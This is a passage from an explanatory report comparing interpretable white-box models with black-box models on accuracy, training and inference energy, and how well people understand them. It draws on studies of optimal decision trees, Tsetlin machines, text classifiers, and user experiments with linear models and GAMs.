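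The loss in accuracy depends on the underlying network. With ResNet50 features, the improved concept model scored 85.5% on ImageNet100, compared with 91.3% for a classifier that used the features directly. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the gap was almost 12 points. With Perception Encoder, the best concept model scored 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for the direct classifier. *Interpretable Machine Learning* is therefore right that a partly readable vision model can sometimes be almost as accurate as a black box. This does not support rule learners, because a large neural network still extracts the visual features, and Tapli and colleagues say that their improved models need further tests for leakage.

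### Tasks without a fixed list of answers

All the rule learners in these experiments assign labels from fixed lists, the longest of which has 52 topics. Writing an essay or a computer program takes thousands of choices, each dependent on the ones before it. A Tsetlin machine could in theory choose one word at a time, with a separate class for every word in the language. Its clauses would have to specify which word should follow any possible beginning, and the problems with synonyms and word order would recur at every step.

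No rule learner competes with black-box models in open-ended writing, programming, translation or conversation. The accuracy gap on these tasks cannot be measured because there is no white-box model to compare.

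## Measurements of training time and energy

Anyone who uses a model pays for it twice, once to train it and again for every prediction. The energy for n predictions is

total = training energy + n × energy per prediction

White-box learners can take much more time and energy to train than to run. A computer may need minutes to find the best small decision tree, but applying the tree takes only a few comparisons. Neither training nor prediction is much of a burden for a bank that retrains a model once a month, but for a battery-powered sensor that classifies sounds every second for ten years, the energy used per prediction is almost all that matters. Most published ratios cover only training or only prediction.

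### Why a small tree takes long to find

Billa and colleagues timed their white-box methods on a single processor core, with no graphics processor (GPU), and limited each final training run to 300 seconds. GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree, took about 100 times as long as a program that grows trees greedily. IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, was even slower, although a GPU would have helped it. EBMs and logistic regression were faster than GOSDT. The researchers let symbolic regression run for the full 300 seconds every time, and longer runs on some of the datasets did not make it more accurate.

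They call the extra time an "interpretability tax". The name is slightly misleading, because greedy trees are also white-box models and were among the fastest methods tested. The extra time produces a smaller tree or a more flexible curve. They also timed no black-box models, so their results can't show whether white-box models as a group take longer to train. Five minutes on one core is little computing time, although tuning multiplies it. Billa and colleagues allowed up to 50 trial settings and 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) for each search. FICO's estimate for building its scorecards, 800 hours of work, is far larger.

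The search is slow because there are so many possible trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees with up to four levels of splits on 20 yes-or-no features. The number follows from working upwards from the bottom of the tree:

- At the lowest level, three features have already been used on the path, so there are 18 options: stop, or split on one of the other 17.
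- One level up, there are 18 features to split on, and each split leaves two branches with 18 options each. With the option to stop, that makes 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833.
- The next level has 1 + 19 × 5,833² options, or about 646 million.
- The top level has 1 + 20 × (646 million)², or about 8.4 × 10¹⁸.

There are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with up to four levels of splits on 20 yes/no features, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 260 years to check them all. A greedy program tries at most 266 splits: 20 at the top, 19 in each of the two branches below, and so on. Each extra level roughly squares the number of trees, so with five levels there are about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, and although GOSDT's bounds rule out nearly all of these trees, calculating the bounds still takes far more work than trying 266 splits.

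Continuous features slow the search further because they have many possible thresholds. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), the first exact method designed for such data struggled with trees of more than three levels. A newer method, ConTree, saves computation by comparing similar splits. If moving an income threshold from €20,000 to €20,100 sends only three training cases to the other side, the best tree with the new threshold can make at most three fewer mistakes than the best tree with the old one. ConTree can skip the new threshold if three fewer mistakes would not beat the best tree found so far.

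### Faster searches that give up the guarantee

Other programs save more time by not proving that their tree is the best. LicketySPLIT (2025) tries every first split and quickly completes the tree below each one with a greedy program. It keeps the split whose completed tree scores best, then does the same inside each branch. This solves XOR, because after a split on A, the greedy program finds B. The method can still fail on parity over three conditions, because after the first split the greedy program still faces an XOR problem and may choose an irrelevant feature.

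PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile, McTavish and colleagues, uses a similar quick completion to find a whole Rashomon set of trees. Suppose the best known tree scores 200, counting its mistakes and the penalty for its leaves, and the user wants every tree within 3% of that, or up to 206. If the quick completions of a split's two branches score 90 and 120, PRAXIS discards the split because the total of 210 is over the limit. This can be a mistake, since a slower search might have found completions that total 205. In the researchers' tests, PRAXIS still recovered almost all of the good trees and ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

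The method's running time for each tree in the set grows at most in proportion to n × k³ × d³, where n is the number of cases, k the number of features and d the depth. Doubling the features from 20 to 40 multiplies this limit by eight, while the number of possible four-level trees grows by a factor of about 66,000. Experts can therefore choose among many good trees on larger datasets than before, for example to avoid a tree that uses a doubtful feature. Proving that no better small tree exists still requires an exact search.

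### Training Tsetlin machines

The training time of a Tsetlin machine depends heavily on the software. The original algorithm adjusts its automata after every training case, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused because a GPU gets its speed from doing many calculations at once. Thambawita and colleagues changed the procedure so that the machine processes a batch of cases together, adds up the feedback and then updates all the automata. One pass through the MNIST digits with a convolutional machine took 354 seconds in an older program on one processor thread and 4 seconds in their program on a GPU. At those speeds, the 30 passes in their test take about three hours in the older program and two minutes in theirs.

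Large batches can reduce accuracy, because feedback from one case can't affect how the model handles the others in the same batch. On a small XOR task with images, accuracy was 99.6% with batches of 50 but only 60.5% with batches of 500. Training time also depends on the program, even for the same kind of Tsetlin machine on the same GPU. An older package took 26 times as long as the new one for each pass through the IMDb film reviews. Comparisons between a Tsetlin machine and a neural network can therefore give very different results depending on which programs are used.

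Lei, Wheeldon and colleagues (2020), in *From arithmetic to logic based AI*, reduced this problem by writing both the Tsetlin machine and the neural network in plain C, without specialised software. The Tsetlin machine used more energy for each pass through the data but learned faster. They report an advantage of up to 15 times in learning speed and energy efficiency. For example, a machine that used twice the energy per pass but needed only a thirtieth as many passes would use a fifteenth of the energy overall. This method compares the two algorithms fairly, but in practice neural networks run on chips and software that engineers have spent years adapting to the multiplications they need, so the advantage could be much smaller.

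### Why logic takes little energy to run

A standard neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. To multiply two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication, a circuit needs 64 AND operations, one for each pair of bits, and then adds up eight rows. A Tsetlin machine needs one AND for each condition in a clause, and then counts the clauses' votes. An ordinary 32-bit processor can do 32 of these ANDs in one instruction. Using fewer operations means that fewer transistors switch, which takes less energy.

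The machine can also skip most of its literals. In *Logic-based Intelligence for Batteryless Sensors*, Bakar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained one to recognise spoken words such as "yes" and "left". Only 84 of its 45,240 automata included their literal in a clause. The device can store the positions of these 84 and skip the rest, which saves memory and computation.

This sparsity matters most in comparisons with binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. These networks don't need full multiplications either, so any advantage a Tsetlin machine has over them must come mainly from reading fewer inputs.

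Other white-box models also take little computation to run. A tree with four levels needs at most four comparisons, and an EBM looks up one number for each curve and adds them. Their energy use gets less attention, probably because it was never a problem.

### Measurements on small devices

In *ETHEREAL*, Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) made Tsetlin machines smaller during training. They noticed that useless literals tend to appear both in clauses that vote for a class and in clauses that vote against it. In the MNIST digits, for example, pixels near the border are almost always blank, whatever the digit. After some normal training, their method finds every literal that occurs on both sides and lowers its counters by half of their range. If the counters run from 1 to 200, one at 190 falls to 90, just below the middle, so a little more feedback can restore the literal. One at 105 falls to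 5, so its literal will probably stay excluded. Normal training then resumes, and the cycle repeats.

Of eight datasets, the method cut the number of included literals most, by 87.54%, on one in which the machine recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. The average clause there shrank from 66 conditions to 8, which also makes it much easier to read, and accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.6%. The cut was between 39% and 46% on six other datasets and about 1% on the last. The largest loss of accuracy on any dataset was 3.4 percentage points.

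Duan and colleagues then measured the energy used for each prediction on a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer found in household appliances. The table gives the results in millijoules for seven of the datasets.

| Task | Random forest | Binarized network | ETHEREAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors | 6.0 | 1,570.8 | 121.3 |
| Breast lumps | 3.3 | 37.6 | 2.8 |
| Gestures from muscle signals | 6.1 | 356.0 | 111.0 |
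| Gas sensors | 6.4 | 283.0 | 105.5 |
| Sports activities | 6.5 | 173.7 | 100.7 |
| Motor faults | 7.8 | 353.8 | 238.4 |
| Phases of a gesture | 6.1 | 388.6 | 341.3 |

The binarized network used more than 10 times as much energy as ETHEREAL on the first two tasks, and about 15 times as much on the eighth dataset, which contains outlines of vehicles. These three results support the headline claim of a more than tenfold saving. The network used about three times as much energy as ETHEREAL on two other tasks, and less than twice as much on the remaining three. It was also a weak baseline on some tasks, such as motor faults, where it was right only 57% of the time, compared with 85% for ETHEREAL.

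The random forest, a black box, used the least energy on every task in the table except breast lumps. On the other six, ETHEREAL used between 15 and 56 times as much. This makes sense because each tree in a forest checks only one path, while a Tsetlin machine has to evaluate all its clauses. But the forest needed more memory. On the activity task it took 1.8 megabytes, compared with half a megabyte for ETHEREAL, which matters on a chip with very little storage. These experiments are evidence that Tsetlin machines are compact, but they don't show that choosing a readable model over a black box saves energy.

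Bakar and colleagues tested battery-free sensors that run on harvested energy, such as solar power, and may lose power several times during one prediction. A Tsetlin machine suits them well because it can calculate each class separately and has few intermediate results to save. To make the models fit, the researchers stored long runs of excluded literals as counts, which shrank the models by up to 99% without changing any prediction.

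They compared these compressed machines with two kinds of binarized network, and whether the machines used more or less energy depended on the kind. Recognising a digit took 9.2 millijoules with the Tsetlin machine, 5.6 with a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input, and 73.6 with a convolutional one, which applies small filters all over the image. For spoken words, the figures were 4.8, 1.6 and 307, so the Tsetlin machine used three times as much energy as the fully connected network and one sixty-fourth as much as the convolutional one. Accuracy was within about five points in each case. The researchers attribute the Tsetlin machine's higher energy use, relative to the fully connected networks, to unpacking the compressed model.

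### Ratios from 52 to 10,000

Literal Labs, a company in Newcastle that sells software for training Tsetlin machines, advertises much larger savings. Each savings ratio depends on the model used for comparison, the task and the hardware.

| Claim | Rival | Task | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 times less energy, 54 times faster | Best published neural network result | Detecting anomalies in the MLPerf Tiny benchmark | Microcontroller board costing $30 |
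| Up to 1,000 times faster | "Neural networks" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Up to 10,000 times less energy | Deep learning, or "traditional GPU training" | Unnamed "key benchmarks" | Not stated |

Literal Labs published the first result in October 2024 in *New Standard in Anomaly Detection*. MLPerf Tiny is a public set of tests for small devices. The company's *Benchmarks & use cases* states that the two models ran on identical hardware. TechRadar's *50x faster 50x thriftier UK AI startup backed by Arm* identifies the board, which has a 280 MHz processor and no dedicated AI chip. The company says its models' accuracy is within 2% of that of comparable neural networks. This claim is specific enough for a competitor to check, but it covers only one task. The random forest results in the ETHEREAL tests suggest that another method that needs little computation might have matched or beaten the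 Tsetlin machine.

Nobody can check the claim of 10,000 in the same way, because Literal Labs repeats it from an article on another website without naming the benchmarks. TechRadar's *'Up to 1,000x faster': AI startup wants to make GPU training obsolete* gives GPU training as the baseline. If that is right, the figure may concern training, while the figure of 52 concerns running a finished model. Comparing the two would then be meaningless.

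Hardware alone can produce very large differences in energy use. Literal Labs cites a chip built for Tsetlin machines that classifies an MNIST digit with 8.6 nanojoules. Bakar and colleagues used 9.2 millijoules for the same task on a general-purpose microcontroller, about a million times as much. Both devices run Tsetlin machines, so little of this difference can come from replacing arithmetic with logic. Comparing the specialized chip with a neural network on an ordinary processor would therefore mostly measure the benefit of specialized hardware.

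Many of these measurements also come from the same group. Rishad Shafik and Alex Yakovlev co-founded Literal Labs and co-wrote both ETHEREAL and the 2020 comparison, and Shafik also co-wrote the study of batteryless sensors. Granmo, who invented the Tsetlin machine, chairs the company's technical steering committee. The academic papers do include results in which the group's own method lost. Measurements by an independent group that tuned both methods equally hard would be better evidence.

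### A robot that plays Towers of Hanoi

The largest energy savings should come from replacing large neural models. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that plays Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of blocks from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

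The first controller was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 recorded episodes, half of them complete games. The second controller was a hybrid that learned symbolic rules, such as which block may go on top of which, from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. A conventional planning program then used the rules to find a sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried out the moves.

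| | π0 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Success on a single move | 87% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the hybrid took about 80 times less energy than training π0, and each game took nearly ten times less. Including the energy used in failed games, the total for each completed three-block game was about 23 kilojoules for π0 and 0.9 for the hybrid. π0's training figure excludes the energy its makers spent on the original model, but many users share that model, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that energy to this one puzzle.

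It is less clear that symbolic rules caused the difference in success. A three-block game takes at least seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time. At 99% per move, the figure is 93%. These figures are close to the measured 34% and 95%, so the hybrid's better handling of single blocks could explain nearly all of the gap. Duggan and colleagues also gave a second version of π0 the correct plan, one step at a time, and it completed no games. They report that π0 failed mainly because it could not reach its targets precisely.

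The four-block game is better evidence that the symbolic part helps. Neither system was trained on four-block games. The hybrid's planner could apply its rules to the extra block, while π0 seemed to repeat the movements for the three-block game.

The hybrid isn't a white-box model, because although a person can read its rules and its plan, neural networks find the blocks in the images and control the arm. People had also helped it by labelling the steps in its demonstrations. The task suits a symbolic planner unusually well, since a few exact rules define it completely, unlike a task such as folding laundry. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and π0, from 2024, was the only model of its kind tested. The study is good evidence that engineers can save energy by leaving explicit rules to a planner, but it doesn't compare a readable controller with a black box.

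### Simple text classifiers and language models

Sorting text into categories gives a more direct comparison, because simple models can do the whole job. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) used a task from public administration, assigning one of 14 topics to each of 378 comments from citizens about where Germany should store nuclear waste. Simple classifiers learned from half of the comments, while language models with up to 72 billion parameters received only instructions and the list of topics. The researchers then measured the energy each model needed to classify the other half.

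Energy use varied by a factor of more than a million, and every simple classifier used less than every language model. A linear model that assigns weights to strings of two or three letters used the least, and it was more accurate than several of the language models. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering used the most energy and were less accurate than the others. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen used a seventh of the energy of the 72-billion-parameter version, and its accuracy was 7 points lower.

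The most accurate model was also linear and took little compute to run, but it was not readable because its inputs came from a neural network that turns each comment into 768 unnamed numbers. The predictions of the model that needed the least compute can be traced to its inputs, although a weight on three letters from the middle of a German word explains little.

The comparison favoured the simple models because they had learned from labelled examples and the language models had not. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, removed this advantage by training five language models further on each of 22 datasets. The language models then clearly outperformed the simple methods, by a reported average of about 7 points on a version of the F1 score. The paper's scores imply a larger gap, about 11 points, between logistic regression on weighted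 words and LLaMA 3.1, one of the best language models tested. The table shows five of the datasets, with the time to train each model and apply it to the test cases.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | LLaMA 3.1 | Time, logistic regression | Time, LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 89.4 | 90.4 | 2.7 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| News stories (AG News) | 91.5 | 95.7 | 6.8 minutes | 14 hours |
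| Medical papers (MEDLINE) | 79.9 | 85.6 | 2.8 hours | 96 hours |
| Computer science papers (DBLP) | 79.2 | 87.8 | 2.3 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| Film reviews | 75.7 | 92.0 | 1.7 seconds | 1.3 hours |

On average, the language models took 590 times as long as the simple methods, but the ratio in the table ranges from about 34 for medical papers to almost 2,800 for film reviews. The benefit also varies. On newsgroup posts, more than two hours of computing raised the score by only one point, because the topic of a post is usually clear from its vocabulary. On short film reviews, where word order and unusual phrases matter, an extra hour closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score.

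Cunha and colleagues measured time but not electricity. Zschache and Hartwig found that time and electricity use rise almost in proportion on the same hardware. The language models also needed a GPU, which usually draws more power than an ordinary processor, so the ratio in energy is probably larger than the ratio in time. An office that sorts a few hundred letters a year could ignore both time and energy and choose the more accurate model. An office that sorts millions of posts a day by topic would use a great deal of electricity for a gain of one point, and could no longer see which words decided each case.

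## Studies of whether people understand white-box models

Giving up accuracy or computing time for a white-box model makes sense only if someone can use what they learn from reading it. Researchers test this by showing people a model and asking them to work out its predictions. In a simulation task, participants work out what the model will predict for a new case. In a "what if" task, they see its prediction for one case and work out how that prediction would change if an input were different. A borrower asks a "what if" question when she wants to know whether she would have got a loan without a wrongly recorded missed payment.

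Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave both tasks to 1,000 people, using models that researchers usually consider readable. Participants made more mistakes when the model took more operations to run. By this measure, even a large tree can be easier to use than a linear model with 20 features, because each case follows only one path through the tree.

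### Estimating apartment prices

The best-known experiments on this question are by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited on a website for small paid tasks. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, about half could see the model's weights and the rest saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour between the other four groups on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

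For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
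| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two weights cut people's error in predicting the model's output by about a third, but people who saw eight weights predicted it less accurately than those who saw none. Having a model improved participants' price estimates by almost $100,000, but seeing how it worked added nothing. Participants would have done better on these apartments by copying the model. Those who saw the two weights said they were slightly more confident in their model than those with the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely.

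The researchers also tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment they invented, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the weights estimated the apartment's price at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for those who could not, so seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

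The third experiment changed the order. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model and people who used an eight-feature model whose coefficients were hidden. But seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at catching the model's mistake, perhaps because they had already looked closely at the apartment.

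In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights were again worse at correcting the model, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who saw the warning. The researchers suspect that information overload causes people busy with the weights to overlook the apartment itself. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding a model's workings until users ask to see them.

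These experiments measure the effect of showing a model's weights to people with no training and little at stake. A tax assessor who used the same model every day might learn its weaknesses. The experiments don't compare white-box models with complex ones, because the model with hidden weights was also a linear regression.

The researchers' own work is also evidence for transparency. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. Because they had time to study the model, they found in advance a fault that people missed when they saw the model in the middle of another task. Doctors found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model through similarly unhurried inspection. A hospital would be wise to have experts examine a model before anyone uses it, rather than rely on each doctor to notice mistakes while treating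 patients.

### Trees and formulas for teachers and property workers

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured models' accuracy and people's understanding of them on the same data. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. Another predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

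The most accurate black box was right 89% of the time on both tasks, and the most accurate white-box model 88%. The gap was wider when the researchers assumed that assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses that the best black box ranked in the top quarter, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best white-box model. There was no such gap for the students.

The researchers then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one white-box model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP charts. Every model came with a description and a list of how much each feature mattered overall. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, then name the model's most important feature.

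There was no significant difference between white-box and black-box models on either task. People predicted the output best with the random forest, shown without SHAP charts in the education study and with them in the housing study. They also rated the white-box models as more confusing. People who felt confused did worse at predicting the output, except with the random forest without charts. Those who did not feel confused seemed to benefit from the extra information.

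People did worst at naming the most important feature when the model was a decision tree. Many picked the feature at the top of the tree, or one at the bottom, although the list they had seen gave the right answer. The tree splits on the top feature first, but another feature can matter more if the tree uses it in several later splits. Breiman's judge made a similar mistake when he read too much into a split on District N.

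The tasks in Bell and colleagues' studies are a weak test of their conclusion that black boxes may be as explainable as white-box models. A teacher can often guess, without understanding the model, that it will mark a student with many past failures as at risk. Each participant also answered only one question of each kind per model, so each study had about 160 answers for white-box models and 160 for black boxes. With so few answers, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The question about the most important feature was also confusing, because it was about the model as a whole but came with a particular student or house.

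The study also didn't ask participants to find the conditions behind one decision and challenge them, which advocates consider the main use of a white-box model. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey. The study does show that giving people a tree diagram or a formula isn't enough for them to understand the model, so a school that wanted its teachers to use a tree would have to train them to read it.

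### Data scientists and the curves of a GAM

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Six examined a GAM from the InterpretML package, and five examined boosted trees explained by SHAP. The two models were about equally accurate.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as might happen when missing values are filled in carelessly. This produced a spike in the predictions at age 38. The table shows how many of the 11 participants noticed each of four faults.

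| Planted fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 |
| Weekly working hours split into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer under three different names | 1 |

Even these low figures come from lenient scoring, which gave a participant credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest effect and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

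A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience confirmed the problem by asking what the score axis on each chart meant. For charts that show the effect of a single feature, only 1.9% of GAM and SHAP users combined described the axis accurately, and another 7.5% were partly correct. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the outcomes in the data. Anyone who mistakes a log-odds score of +0.7 for a probability of 70% will misread every curve.

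The researchers swapped the feature names in some charts for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the GAM, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants considered the model ready, and few mentioned suspicions about it.

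The comparison favours white-box models. GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident and found the work less demanding. Several of the researchers had helped to develop InterpretML, so they had an interest in this result, but they also openly reported how badly people read its charts. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. That is a reason to train readers, but Kaur and colleagues also found that some experienced people trusted their intuition and barely looked at the evidence.

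### Heat maps, effort and unfamiliar features

Heat maps of feature pairs are harder to read than single curves. In a GAM for bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour can be spread over one curve and seven heat maps, one for each feature it is paired with. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents a GAM that replaces the heat maps with several curves for the same feature, such as one for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

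Its developers asked 25 people how the predicted number of rentals would change as the hour changed. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. Among the 13 who considered themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%, so expertise did not make the heat maps easier to use. The study was small, and its designers did not balance the order of the two formats or the datasets, so some of the improvement may come from practice or easier questions.

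Participants still got almost half of the questions wrong with the better format, and using curves alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Across 24 datasets, an EBM with pair tables predicted clearly better than one without them on 11 and clearly worse on only one. EBMs include pair tables by default, so some of the accuracy that makes them competitive can come from these tables, which people find the hardest part of the model to read.

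Other researchers are trying to predict such difficulties. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) presents a computer model of how people use rules and weights to answer simulation and "what if" questions. The researchers vary one of its settings, an opportunity cost, to see which of six wine properties a simulated reader would rely on. If simulated readers behave enough like real ones, developers could use them to discard the worst designs before recruiting participants.

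A short rule also fails if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's income was below 40,000 and her "character" was too low. She can check the first reason but can hardly dispute the second. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They then kept the five best-understood of the ten features most useful for prediction. They report that accuracy stayed high but have not yet tested whether readers understand the resulting explanations better.

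### Traceable but not readable

Some limits of white-box models are clear without an experiment. A prediction is traceable if someone with unlimited time could follow every step from the inputs to the result. A model is readable if its intended readers can follow those steps in the time they have and draw the right conclusion.

A person can trace the decisions of a large Tsetlin machine, but it has too many clauses to read in practice. The one that Thambawita and colleagues used for film reviews has 10,000 clauses for each of two classes. At ten seconds per clause, a person would need about 56 hours to trace one review. A program can check the clauses and list only those that voted, but the list may still be far too long for a person to judge.

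Advocates reply that developers should cap a model's size, for example at seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The results of Slack and colleagues support smaller models in general, but the apartment experiments cast doubt on any particular number. In those experiments, people who saw a model's eight weights, only one more than that cap, predicted its output worse than people who saw none. Counting elements can also mislead, since a model with only seven clauses has 56 conditions if each clause has eight. In the benchmarks of small models, a strict cap also reduced accuracy a lot on some datasets.

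### Conditions that make no difference

Even a small tree can give a reader irrelevant reasons. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva have drawn attention to tree paths with conditions that the prediction does not depend on. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job and no missed payment, and also anyone who has a guarantor and wants a small loan. A tree for this policy might check the job first. An applicant who has a steady job, has missed a payment and has no guarantor would follow this path:

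steady job → missed payment → no guarantor → decline

Her steady job made no difference, because the tree would also have led to a refusal without it. But a letter that copied her path through the tree would list the job as one of the reasons.

A better algorithm for finding the tree can't solve this, because the policy offers two separate ways to qualify and a tree has to start with one of them. Whichever of the four features comes first, some declined applicants will have it on their path even though it did not affect their result. If the tree checks for a guarantor first, for example, this happens to an applicant who has a guarantor but no job and wants a large loan.

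The advocates propose removing redundant conditions after the tree has made its prediction. A program takes each condition off the list in turn and checks whether any leaf with the opposite prediction is compatible with the remaining ones. If not, the condition was redundant and stays off. Each check takes at most one pass through the leaves, so this is fast even for a big tree. For the applicant above, it leaves "missed payment" and "no guarantor", which are enough for a refusal whatever her job or loan size.

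The shortened explanation is exactly true of the model, unlike many post-hoc explanations. But an applicant cannot always work out from it how to get approved. Somebody refused for having no job and no guarantor could find a guarantor and be refused again because the loan was too large. To give useful advice, the lender would also have to run the tree with the changes the applicant was considering.

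### Correlated features and rival explanations

A GAM with overlapping features can split their combined effect between them in several ways, as the toy EBM showed. Suppose every past borrower spent exactly a third of their income on rent. The three models in this table would then give identical predictions for all of them.

| Model | Points per €1,000 of monthly income | Points per €1,000 of monthly rent | Total for income €3,000, rent €1,000 | Total for income €3,000, rent €1,500 |
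|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0 | +30 | 30 | 45 |
| C | +16 | −18 | 48 − 18 = 30 | 48 − 27 = 21 |

An applicant with an income of €3,000 and a rent of €1,000 gets 30 points from every model, but only model C deducts points for rent. No test on the past borrowers could show which model is best. The choice starts to matter when someone applies whose rent is half her income. Model B absurdly gives her more points for the higher rent, while model C gives her fewer.

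Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the general problem. If some curve h₁ of one feature is nearly equal to some curve h₂ of another, then for any number Δ

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

so the model can move any amount of the effect from one curve to the other with almost no change in its predictions. In the table, h₁ is income and h₂ is three times rent. Starting from model A, Δ = −10 gives model B and Δ = 6 gives model C.

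The problem doesn't require features to match perfectly, which real ones rarely do. Zhang and colleagues used simulated data in which three features determined the outcome, apart from random noise, and a fourth almost determined one of those three. A GAM with the right three features had a typical error of 0.528, and one in which the fourth feature replaced the one it predicted had an error of 0.539. The noise alone accounts for about 0.5, so someone who saw only the second model would have little reason to suspect that it left out a feature that acts directly on the outcome.

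Some developers penalize correlated curves during training. This can make a model more stable, but if two features are identical, the model picks one arbitrarily. A penalty on ordinary correlation also misses nonlinear relationships. The way an EBM spreads credit between features is also a choice that the data can't justify. A lender could distinguish the three models in the table by collecting data on people whose rents vary more for a given income.

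Another reply is to show experts several good models from the Rashomon set. Zhang and colleagues consider this currently the best compromise for learning about the data, though they think a single stable model may be enough for automating decisions. A credit analyst who saw all three models in the table could reject B because it rewards high rents, and then decide openly whether rent should count against an applicant at all, instead of leaving that choice to the software.

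Several models also take longer to read than one. None of the experiments described here tested whether people can compare several models without getting confused. The participants who struggled with eight visible weights had only one linear model to understand.
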